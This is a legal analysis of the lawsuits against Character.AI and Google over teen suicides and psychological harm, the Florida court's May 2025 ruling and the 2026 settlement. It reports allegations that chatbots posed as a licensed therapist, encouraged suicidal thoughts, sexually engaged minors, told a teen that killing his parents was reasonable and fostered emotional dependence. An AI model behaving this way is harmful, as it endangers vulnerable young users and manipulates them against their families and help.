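# What the January 2026 Character.AI settlement means for AI chatbot product liability

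## The lawsuits, the settlement and its completion

Character.AI is an online service where people talk with chatbots that play characters, some fictional and some modelled on real people. Many are companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship with the user. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, former Google engineers, founded the company behind the service, Character Technologies, in 2021. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The families alleged that the chatbots had led their children to suicide or caused them serious psychological harm. The court filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, Fortune).

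The oldest of the suits, Garcia v. Character Technologies, was the first of its kind to survive a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case early because the claims would fail even if the alleged facts were true. It settled before a jury heard any evidence. Lawyers and commentators disagree about what the outcome means for other chatbot makers. Some take it as a sign that these companies now have to answer for harm to their users. Others stress the legal questions that no court decided, and sceptics point out that defendants settle for many reasons, some of which have little to do with fault.

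### What the families alleged

Megan Garcia filed the Florida suit on 22 October 2024 in federal court in the Middle District of Florida (No. 6:24-cv-01903). Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversations on Character.AI, including with a chatbot modelled on a "Game of Thrones" character. Lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, who announced the suit, said the complaint contained evidence that a chatbot had posed as a licensed therapist, encouraged suicidal thoughts and held highly sexualised conversations with the boy.

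The complaint also alleged that the company had no adequate measures to stop a child from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, and that the platform did not respond properly when Setzer began to express thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, CNN, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). According to court documents, he was messaging the chatbot in the moments before his death. In written testimony to the US Senate in September 2025, Garcia (2025) alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and gain a child's trust, and to keep children engaged by taking the place of the people in their lives.

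Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Shazeer and De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Character.AI was a separate company from Google, but the families' lawyers argued, according to Nolan, that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google and left in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built. Google hired both men back in August 2024, in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a case-by-case account of the court papers, Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services does not amount to aiding and abetting. In a May 2025 order, the Florida judge dropped Alphabet from the case and let most of Garcia's claims go ahead.

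Two Texas families filed the second suit on 9 December 2024, in the Eastern District of Texas (2:24-cv-01014), against the same five defendants. Both children were alive, so the suit concerned injury and continuing danger, not wrongful death. One was J.F., a 17-year-old with autism. His mother, A.F. (2025), told senators in *Testimony of A.F* that he had downloaded the app in 2023, when the Apple store rated it suitable from age 12. Within months, by her account, he had daily panic attacks, stopped eating and bathing, lost 20 pounds and harmed himself. The complaint alleges that a chatbot told him that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time, and that chatbots sexually exploited him, turned him against his family's church and discouraged him from seeking help. The other child was B.R., an 11-year-old girl. Her part of the case added a privacy claim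 that the company had collected personal data from children under 13 without verified parental consent.

Besides seeking money, the Texas families asked the court to order Character.AI offline until the defendants could show that they had cured the defects. The court never came close to deciding that request, and Moen found no ruling on the merits in the docket, the court's list of filings and orders. A.F. testified that the company had pushed her into arbitration, a private hearing that replaces court, by relying on a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. She said that when she began arbitration to contest the contract, the company refused to take part.

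Three more suits followed in mid-September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. The three families blamed the companies for harms including a suicide and an attempted suicide, according to the legal news service Law360's page on one of the Colorado cases, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. In that case, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued over alleged harm to their 13-year-old. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports that one of the new complaints accused the programmers of designing a product that would abuse children and then marketing it to them under a "safe for kids rating".

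| Suit | Court | Filed | Alleged harm | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | M.D. Florida, 6:24-cv-01903 | 22 October 2024 | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google; Alphabet until May 2025 |
| A.F. and A.R. | E.D. Texas, 2:24-cv-01014 | 9 December 2024 | Psychological harm to a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old | The same, with Alphabet |
| Montoya | D. Colorado, 1:25-cv-02907 | 15 September 2025 | Suicide of a 13-year-old | The same, with Alphabet |
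| E.S. | D. Colorado, 1:25-cv-02906 | September 2025 | Psychological harm to a minor | Character Technologies, Google and others |
| New York suit | Federal district court in New York | September 2025 | Psychological harm to a minor | Character Technologies, Google and others |

Published counts of the settled suits differ. Duffy reports five, Garcia's case and four others. Moen counts four dismissals in October 2026: Garcia's, the Texas suit, Montoya and the New York suit. The missing case is most likely E.S., the second Colorado suit, which is easy to overlook because the same court received it at the same time as Montoya. Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* includes the January settlement news on its page for that case, so five is the better figure for lawsuits. The number of families is higher because the Texas suit joined two of them. It may be higher still, because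 the New York plaintiff's notice of dismissal, which Moen quotes, describes a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants". That wording could include families who made claims against the companies without filing a public lawsuit, but the public record does not show how many there were.

### The law behind the claims

Most of the families' claims were based on product liability, the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defects in their products. For example, a company might sell an electric heater without a switch that cuts the power if it falls over. If a child knocks one over and is burned when it sets a curtain alight, the company could be liable.

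The missing cut-off switch is a design defect, meaning a flaw in how the company planned the product, so every heater of that model has it. A loose wire in a single heater would be a manufacturing defect. Under strict liability, the family has to prove that the heater was defective and that the defect caused the burns, but not that the maker was careless. In many states, including Texas, the family also has to show that the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, which should not be hard for a heater with no cut-off switch.

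A negligence claim also requires the family to prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care. The family might use internal records showing that engineers saw test heaters start fires and left the switch out to save money. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about, for example, if the box had no warning about curtains. This claim can succeed even if the design could not have been better, because some useful products are dangerous however well a company builds them.

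The Texas complaint follows this pattern closely. Its design claim is that Character.AI was not reasonably safe for ordinary consumers, particularly young people, because of the defendants' choices about training data and what the system should optimise for. On safer designs, the lawyers alleged that the defendants could have substantially reduced the harm to minors at little or no extra cost. The failure-to-warn claim is that parents and children had no way to know of the danger. The negligence claim is that the defendants released the product even though they knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that it would harm a significant number of minors. The families accused Google of aiding and abetting by giving the product's makers substantial help while knowing the product was defective.

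The Florida suit made similar claims and added others. Alongside strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, Tech Policy Press's tracker of technology lawsuits lists claims that the defendants broke Florida's law against deceptive and unfair business practices, unjustly enriched themselves and intentionally caused emotional distress. It also lists negligence per se, in which the plaintiff proves carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the victim. In the Texas case, the laws at issue included those against sexually soliciting minors and providing mental health services without a licence.

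Plaintiffs commonly plead many theories at once. Here, if a judge decided that a chatbot is not a product, the strict liability claims would fail, but the claims for deceptive practices and some of the negligence claims might survive. The comparison between a chatbot and a heater is weakest on causation. An investigator can often trace a fire to its source, but Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, notes that many factors influence a suicide, so a jury would have to weigh the chatbot's part in each death separately.

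### What a settlement does in law

A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiffs give up their claims and the defendants give something in return, usually money. The court then closes the case without deciding who was right. The contract binds only those who sign it, so another family with a similar complaint against Character.AI keeps any right to sue it already had, as does a state attorney general.

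A defendant who settles does not admit liability unless the agreement says so, and many agreements expressly deny it. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also bars parties from using a settlement payment to prove that the disputed claim was valid. Without this rule, fewer defendants would settle, because a payment to one family could be used as an admission of liability in the next family's trial.

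A settlement also does not set a precedent. Precedent comes from rulings, in which a judge applies the law to a dispute and gives reasons. Later courts must follow a ruling that is binding on them, and may follow one that is only persuasive if they find it convincing. A settlement contains no ruling of either kind, and it halts the work that might have led to one. Discovery stops, so the two sides no longer have to hand over documents and give testimony, and there is no trial record from which anyone can appeal.

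A minor generally cannot make a binding agreement to give up a legal claim, and a parent's agreement on the child's behalf is not enough. A judge, or someone the court appoints, must approve the terms. This usually means checking that the sum is fair, that the lawyers' share is reasonable and that the money will be safe until the child grows up. With several injured minors in several states, this requirement largely explains why an agreement announced in January took until October to complete.

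### From the January notice to the October dismissals

On 6 January 2026, the parties in the Texas case asked the court to pause it because they had reached a settlement that they said would probably resolve the similar cases too, according to Mealey's' *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). The next day, the parties in Garcia notified the Florida court that they had "agreed to a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them" (quoted in LexisNexis' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). A mediated settlement is one reached with the help of a neutral third person, and "in principle" means that the parties have agreed on the main terms but must still write up the agreement and, where minors are involved, get a court's approval. MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents*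 (2026) reported requests to pause the litigation in all four states.

JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* explains that the Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, for good cause, to reopen the suit. A dismissal on these terms takes a case off the judge's active list but lets the plaintiffs return to court if the deal fails. Some January headlines nevertheless read as though the settlement was already final. In mid-February, Calvert was still writing of settlements that "may soon arrive".

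By then the lawyers had begun arguing over fees. An Orlando law firm asked the Florida court for a share of the pending settlement and said it had not been kept informed about the deal. A former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless", and on 24 February the court ordered the firm to produce supporting documents, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

The 90 days ended in early April with the approvals still pending. In July, according to the New York notice of dismissal that Moen quotes, the global settlement was approved by a California probate court, a type of court that deals mainly with the estates of people who have died and the affairs of people who cannot act for themselves, including children. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reported that at the end of July the parties told the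 judges in Colorado that they had signed settlement agreements there and were "awaiting necessary judicial approvals of a minor settlement".

Those further approvals came on 11 October, when a referee, appointed by a court to decide a matter in a judge's place, approved each individual settlement. The next day Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure in which a company reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms. On 15 October Garcia's side filed a notice of dismissal with prejudice, which bars a plaintiff from bringing the same claims again. The notice referred to the "receipt of all required court approvals". The Texas court dismissed its case on the same terms on 21 October, after a joint motion, and Moen reports that the Montoya and New York suits also ended with prejudice that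 month.

The evidence is thinner for the later steps than for the January filings, which several news organisations reported independently. The account of the probate court's July approval, the referee's decision and the October dismissals comes from Moen's reading of the court papers. The MLex report from Colorado supports that sequence, since it describes the parties in late July as having signed agreements but still waiting for a judge's approval. For E.S., the last step with a reported date is the signing of the Colorado agreements.

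### What the parties have disclosed

The public can find out who sued whom, what the plaintiffs alleged and roughly when each case closed. The defendants admitted no liability in their filings. These were individual suits rather than a class action, as OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes, so other Character.AI users have no settlement fund to claim from.

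The settlement amounts are confidential, and the fee dispute in Florida does not reveal them. The dispute does suggest that money was part of the settlement, because the Orlando firm was asking for a contingency fee, which is a percentage of whatever the client recovers. The parties have not disclosed how they divided the cost between Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, and the division matters more than it did in January because one of the four is now bankrupt. The date of payment is also uncertain, since the October notice in Garcia's case refers to court approvals rather than payment.

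It is also unknown whether the defendants promised to change the product. About a week after the January filings, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that represented the families, issued a joint statement. Duffy quotes it as praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens" and as promising that the company would press others in the industry to adopt similar standards. A press statement like this creates no duty that a court would enforce, and it does not show whether the settlement agreement contains one. Character.AI's best-known safety measure, its ban on open-ended chat for users under 18, dates from October 2025, more than two months before the parties announced a deal. The ban may have made a settlement easier to reach, but its timing is no reason to think it was one of the terms. Neither side has said what happened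 to the Texas families' demand that the service go offline until the company had made it safe.

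## What the Florida court ruled before the parties settled

The main ruling in the settled cases is the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which Judge Anne Conway signed on 20 May 2025. Ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss Garcia's suit, she dismissed one claim and let the rest go ahead against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

### What a motion to dismiss tests

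A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether the facts and inferences together support a plausible legal claim. Bare conclusions are not enough, so a plaintiff who calls a product "defective" must also describe what was wrong with it. Neither side has to prove anything at this stage, and the judge does not weigh the evidence.

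The ruling therefore did not establish that any of Garcia's allegations were true. She alleged, for example, that Google had gained access to her son's data, and Conway let the related claim proceed while accepting that "discovery may reveal such to be untrue". The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway also could not consider what Google might have done to fix the problems its employees had raised in 2021. That evidence would have mattered at summary judgment, when a judge reviews what discovery produced and decides whether a jury still has anything to decide, but the case settled before then.

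Conway ruled that Garcia could try to prove that the large language model behind the chatbots, the system that generates their text, is a defective product. Garcia's lawyers described the result more strongly in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), writing that Conway had reached the "core issue" of whether the model is a defective product.

### The line between the app and its characters' words

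A strict liability claim in Florida requires a "product". The state's supreme court took its rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US injury law, which does not define the word but gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. They could cite earlier cases in which courts had refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. In Wilson v. Midway Games, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product for the purposes of her claim, because the alleged harm came from its expressive content.

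Conway found that courts disagreed about whether social media platforms are products, and she followed those that separate software from the ideas it conveys. A Florida trial court had done this in Brookes v. Lyft, where a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. The complaint was about how the app worked, so the court treated the app as a product. Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

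For example, Garcia alleged that the app did not verify its users' ages. The company could have added an age check without changing any character's dialogue, so this claim is about the app. By contrast, one character asked Setzer not to "entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women". A claim that this message was itself the defect would be about expression, and Conway's ruling would not allow it as a product liability claim.

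The message could still be evidence in the claim about age checks. Conway accepted that the conversations may have been what ultimately harmed Setzer, but reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". On that reasoning, a plaintiff can use a chatbot's words to show how a design defect led to an injury.

A design that rewards emotional attachment is much harder to classify as either design or speech. Suppose a company trains its model to favour replies that keep people talking, and its characters start to profess love and beg users not to leave. A plaintiff would call the training goal a design decision that the company made before any of these conversations. The company would answer that the supposed defect appears only in the characters' words, so a jury could not find the design defective without also condemning the speech.

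Conway did not rule on that exact example, but some of her reasoning would help the plaintiff. She counted the characters' human mannerisms among the app's design choices, along with the missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The mannerisms in the complaint include not only an interface feature, an ellipsis that makes a character seem to be typing, but also stuttering and "Uhm" in the text itself. Her idea of design therefore covers at least some features of what a chatbot writes, though she did not explain how far it extends.

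Goldman calls the distinction "illusory" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is strong for claims about emotional attachment but weak for claims about age checks, which a jury could assess without reading any conversations. Goldman also argues that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that a missing age check cannot be a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring one. The Supreme Court has since weakened that last argument by upholding, in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors.

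### Whether the output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. The amendment limits the government, but it can also protect a private defendant, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power to penalise it. As Conway described the argument, the defendants relied on their users' right to receive speech, not on the company's own right to publish it. Goldman suggests they chose this argument to avoid taking a position on who publishes a chatbot's words, which could matter in other kinds of case, such as defamation.

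Garcia replied that the company could not invoke other people's rights. Conway disagreed, relying on cases such as Craig v. Boren, in which the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying beer. Garcia's suit sought to restrict the distribution of Character.AI, so the company could likewise assert its users' rights.

The company still had to show that the chatbots' output was speech. The defendants compared talking to a character with talking to a computer-controlled figure in a video game, or to another person on social media. Conway said they had not explained how the output resembled these protected forms of expression. Video games are protected, she noted, because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot.

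Conway found Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, more helpful. Barrett had asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts those are. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked closer to that situation "at this stage of the litigation", and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

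Conway left the question open, although Courthouse News reported that she had said the company's language models "are not speech". A critical commentary from the American Enterprise Institute more accurately described her position as one she might make final after discovery and summary judgment. Conway cited a Florida ruling in which a judge had refused to dismiss allegations while the case was "in its infancy", because there was no binding authority and the non-binding rulings conflicted. Character Technologies could have raised the defence again with evidence about how its model worked.

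That evidence could have mattered, because much of the disagreement is about how far people shape a chatbot's words. The digital rights group EFF argued in a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology that the output can reflect expressive choices by a chatbot's creators and users. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that the text lacks human intent because a model generates it statistically. The clinic also argued that the court could not settle the issue without a factual record, and Conway's caution was in line with that argument. Goldman thinks no record was needed, because stringing words together is speech.

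The case might have continued even if the court had ruled that the chatbot's output was speech. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, law professor Mary Anne Franks notes that the Constitution does not protect all speech and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

In a footnote to the order, Conway wrote that a chatbot is not a "person" and has no constitutional rights of its own, citing Miles v. City Council of Augusta, a 1983 case about a talking cat called Blackie. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts that the judges saw no need for Blackie's owners to assert his rights, because he could "clearly speak for himself". The footnote has little effect on the defendants' argument, which relied on the rights of human users.

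### Section 230

Conway did not discuss Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on the case against Character.AI, said in October 2025 that the company had not used it as a defence in Garcia's suit. He saw this as "kind of a recognition" that the defence would probably fail for chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*).

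That may be right, but defendants also leave out arguments for tactical reasons, and Furlong was not a neutral observer. Still, the legal difficulty is real. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan that Section 230 often still applies when an AI system extracts quotations or snippets from other people's material, but that chatbots generate new text. Character.AI might have replied that users create many of its characters by supplying a name and a description. Garcia anticipated that reply in her complaint, alleging that such characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data. Conway had no reason to choose between these positions, so neither side can cite her order as authority on Section 230.

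### The claims against Google

Conway let the claims against Google proceed on two theories, and each depended on facts that Garcia would later have had to prove.

One theory treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part can be liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the company "substantially participates" in building the part into the finished product and that integration creates the defect. Conway said it would not be enough that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, a chatbot model its founders had worked on at Google. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI's design, and that the product could not have existed without Google's computing hardware. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike character, which led Setzer to read too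 much into its words.

Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for what others build with it. The two tests limit this somewhat, because the supplier of a non-defective component is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating it. Conway contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. A court had found that this collaboration alone was not substantial participation.

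The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help in committing it. To show knowledge, Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models, including the risk that people would "ascribe too much meaning" to their text. Conway found it plausible to infer that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. But the research concerned Google's own models, so using it to prove knowledge about Character.AI would have required evidence that the two systems shared the same flaws.

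On substantial help, Conway distinguished Twitter v. Taamneh, in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by providing services that ISIS used just as other users did. She wrote that Google's cloud services were different because they were available only to sophisticated customers and "catered to fit Character Technologies' specific needs".

Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), disputed this in a proposed brief. They argued that the alleged tailoring was only Character Technologies choosing and configuring Google's publicly available tools, as any business customer does. They warned that if this counted as substantial help, web hosts and payment processors could be liable for their customers' wrongs. The point about tailoring is good, and Google's contracts and technical records might have resolved it. The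 warning is overstated, because a payment processor that did not actually know of the wrongdoing would still have a defence.

### The founders, Alphabet and the other claims

Garcia asked at a hearing on 28 April 2025 to drop Alphabet, Google's parent company, from the case. Conway therefore dismissed the claims against Alphabet without prejudice, which left Garcia free to bring them again. Conway did not decide whether Alphabet could be liable.

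The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Garcia answered that they had controlled Character Technologies so completely, and for an improper purpose, that the company was merely their "alter ego". Conway refused to dismiss them for now and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on the issue, after which they could ask again. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* says this "pierced the corporate veil", which means holding owners responsible for their company's acts, but Conway had only allowed Garcia to look for grounds to do so. Both founders renewed their motions that August, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025), and Law360 reports that Garcia was still opposing one founder's exit in December, a month before the settlement.

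The remaining disputes were over individual claims:

| Claim | Defendants' objection | Conway's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | They owed Setzer no duty of care | Proceeds: they allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Negligence per se, under a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for under-16s | The complaint described no simulated sexual activity | Proceeds: both sides had offered only conclusory statements |
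| Failure to warn | Garcia did not allege a habit of reading warnings or monitoring her son's technology | Proceeds: she alleged that she would have kept him off the app had she known the dangers |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | The complaint did not allege that deception had harmed Setzer | Proceeds: he allegedly believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Setzer received premium features in return | Proceeds: too early to say whether he got enough for his fees and data |
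| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous or aimed at Garcia | Dismissed, with no chance to amend |

The negligence ruling matters for other suicide cases. Under Florida law, a person ordinarily has no duty to prevent another's suicide, but someone who takes custody of a person can assume that duty. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. Conway relied instead on a general rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions against it.

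The claim for emotional distress failed because Florida courts set a very high bar for "outrageous" conduct and typically look for offensive physical contact, while all of Setzer's interactions took place through electronic devices. Conway added that the conduct was directed at Setzer and that his mother was not present to witness it. Because she was applying a narrow legal test, her ruling does not mean she thought the company had behaved acceptably.

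### A persuasive ruling that no higher court reviewed

Conway is a trial judge, so judges in later chatbot cases can consider her order but do not have to follow it. Because product liability is mostly state law, her view of what counts as a product does not bind Florida's state courts either. Some of her sources had no more authority than her order. For instance, she quoted a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr and acknowledged in a footnote that the court had never adopted it.

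Conway was also free to disregard rulings from elsewhere, but Goldman criticises her for not discussing Angelilli v. Activision and explaining why she took a different view. In that case, a court in Illinois rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive, partly because the First Amendment protects expression even when it is highly engaging.

Character Technologies and Google each asked the judge for permission to appeal early, and their requests covered the First Amendment and aiding-and-abetting rulings. A defendant in federal court cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, but the judge can permit an early appeal on a debatable legal question if it might significantly speed up the case, as *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* from FIRE, a free-speech group, explains. FIRE supported Character Technologies' request. Garcia's side answered that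 the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but that resolving them would do little to advance the litigation, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025).

Conway declined to accept briefs from outside groups, which she considered unhelpful in deciding whether to allow an appeal (Mealey's, *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025). She then refused permission to appeal. Two of her reasons were that the case would continue even if the defendants won the appeal, and that the appeal court would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations as well as the law (MLex, *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*, 2025).

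The defendants would therefore have had to wait, most likely until a final judgment, to challenge her rulings on speech and on Google's liability. The parties settled before there was one. In April 2026 the court extended their deadline to complete the deal or reopen the suit, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026). That later order dealt with lawyers' fees and struck out the Orlando firm's claim to a share of the settlement because the firm's own documents did not support it.

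## The view that the settlement made chatbot makers answerable

The defendants settled while Conway's order still stood against them, and many advocates and plaintiffs' lawyers concluded that the settlement had finally made AI companies answer for harm to their users. *Character.AI Lawsuit Settlement* (2026), a web page where the Lyon Firm seeks plaintiffs as clients, calls the deal "a watershed moment in artificial intelligence accountability". In the press, JURIST described it as a "landmark settlement", and eWeek's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* (2026) called the agreements "the first major legal accountability for AI companies" over harm to teenagers' mental health.

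Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, was more cautious. In its *Statement on Google and Character.AI Settlement with Families* (2026), policy counsel Haley Hinkle was pleased that the families would receive "some small measure of justice" but said nobody should treat the settlement as an ending. She wanted Congress to pass a law on chatbots and children.

The families' lawyers declined to comment in the first days, according to Tiku's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (Washington Post, 2026). A week later, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Character.AI issued a joint statement, which Duffy quotes, saying the families would continue "their education and advocacy efforts". Both sides had to agree on the wording, so the statement is weak evidence of what the families thought of the deal. The Bureau of Investigative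 Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) shows that six months later, Character.AI was still answering reporters' questions by repeating the statement's praise for the company's safety record nearly word for word.

### The case for calling it accountability

The families settled much sooner than they could have finished a trial and appeals. Garcia had an agreement in principle less than 15 months after suing, and the Colorado and New York families had one in under four months. A.F., the mother in the Texas case, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the company had warned her family they would be "stuck in appeals for years" unless they agreed to arbitration. She also said the company had made her son give a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of his treatment team. The settlement meant he would not have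 to testify again at trial.

Character.AI's later bankruptcy strengthens this argument. The referee approved the individual settlements the day before the company filed for Chapter 11. A family still waiting for trial would have become a creditor with an unproven claim. The settling families' advantage depends partly on whether the defendants had already paid them.

Google's decision to join the settlement also supports this view, because Google had denied any part in making the app. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Google argued that the complaint did not identify any Google component inside Character.AI. Google settled anyway, which suggests that a company can face a serious legal risk from a chatbot sold under someone else's name. However, no court decided that Google was liable, and companies often settle claims they expect to win, so eWeek goes too far in writing that the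 licensing deal "made Google liable". Google's ties to Character.AI's founders were also unusually close, so its decision is weaker evidence of the risk to an ordinary investor or cloud provider.

The families had a strong bargaining position because most of Garcia's claims had survived the motion to dismiss. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers and the head of Tech Justice Law, said in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology that Conway had recognised a grieving mother's right to hold tech companies "accountable for marketing a defective product". That overstates the order, but lawyers outside the case also thought it was important. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, from the corporate law firm Morrison Foerster, predicted that it would have "a significant impact" on product liability law. By settling, the defendants gave up their chance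 to have an appeal court overturn the order, so later plaintiffs can still cite it.

Supporters also expect the settlement to influence companies that had no part in it. A chatbot maker that expects to pay for injuries has to set money aside or buy insurance, and an insurer may charge less for a safer product. More claims seem likely. Jain told the Bureau that about 250 people had contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they blamed on chatbots. Even Calvert, who thinks the First Amendment protects chatbot output, advised chatbot makers to reduce their risk, noting that many law firms were building practices around AI suicide cases. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

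To budget for these claims, however, a company or insurer needs to know how many to expect and roughly what each will cost. The settlement offers little guidance on cost because the amounts are confidential. The parties have not disclosed whether any insurer contributed, so the supposed effect on insurance is an inference from how liability usually works.

### Character.AI's changes for minors

Changes to the product would be stronger evidence of accountability than anything the parties said about the deal. The biggest change came on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. It had previously accepted users from the age of 13. Until then, it would limit minors to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. After the ban, they could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters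 (Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban as in force from 25 November.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the ban would affect about 10% of the service's 20 million users. The true share of minors may have been higher. While the company was still preparing the ban, a guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, noted that users typed in their own date of birth and could easily enter a false one. To enforce the ban, the company combined its own age-estimating model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

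People on the plaintiffs' side disagreed about how much credit the company deserved. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that it was "the only time in 30 years of litigation" he had seen a company "take responsibility in this manner". He added that developers still had to answer for what they had already done. Garcia called the age checks "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved". In NBC News' *Mom who sued Character.AI over son's suicide*, she said the ban came "too late" and that the company should not have released chatbots to children without proper safeguards.

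In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI’s New Age Restriction* (2025), Jain welcomed the ban as "a good first step" but said it left in place the design features that make people emotionally dependent on a chatbot, which can harm adults too. She also worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off children who were already dependent. Both lawyers had an interest in how the public saw the ban. Bergman was representing clients in litigation that the company settled about ten weeks later, and Jain's organisation has continued to sue chatbot makers, filing three new cases against OpenAI in October 2026 (Tech Justice Law (2026)).

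Jain's criticism better describes what the ban achieved. The ban removed the most dangerous feature for any minor whom the age checks caught, but the company kept the same kind of open-ended chat for adults. Nearly a year later, Oregon and a bipartisan coalition of states raised "serious concerns about the company’s safety and privacy practices" in a notice filed in the bankruptcy case, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026). The settlement also does not stop the company or a buyer from lifting the ban, unless the confidential agreement contains a promise to keep it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) makes the same point about voluntary safety features at Google and OpenAI, which those companies can "quietly" withdraw.

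### Lawsuits, regulators and publicity

The ban came before the settlement, so the settlement cannot have caused it. The lawsuits might have, but regulators and journalists were putting pressure on the company at the same time.

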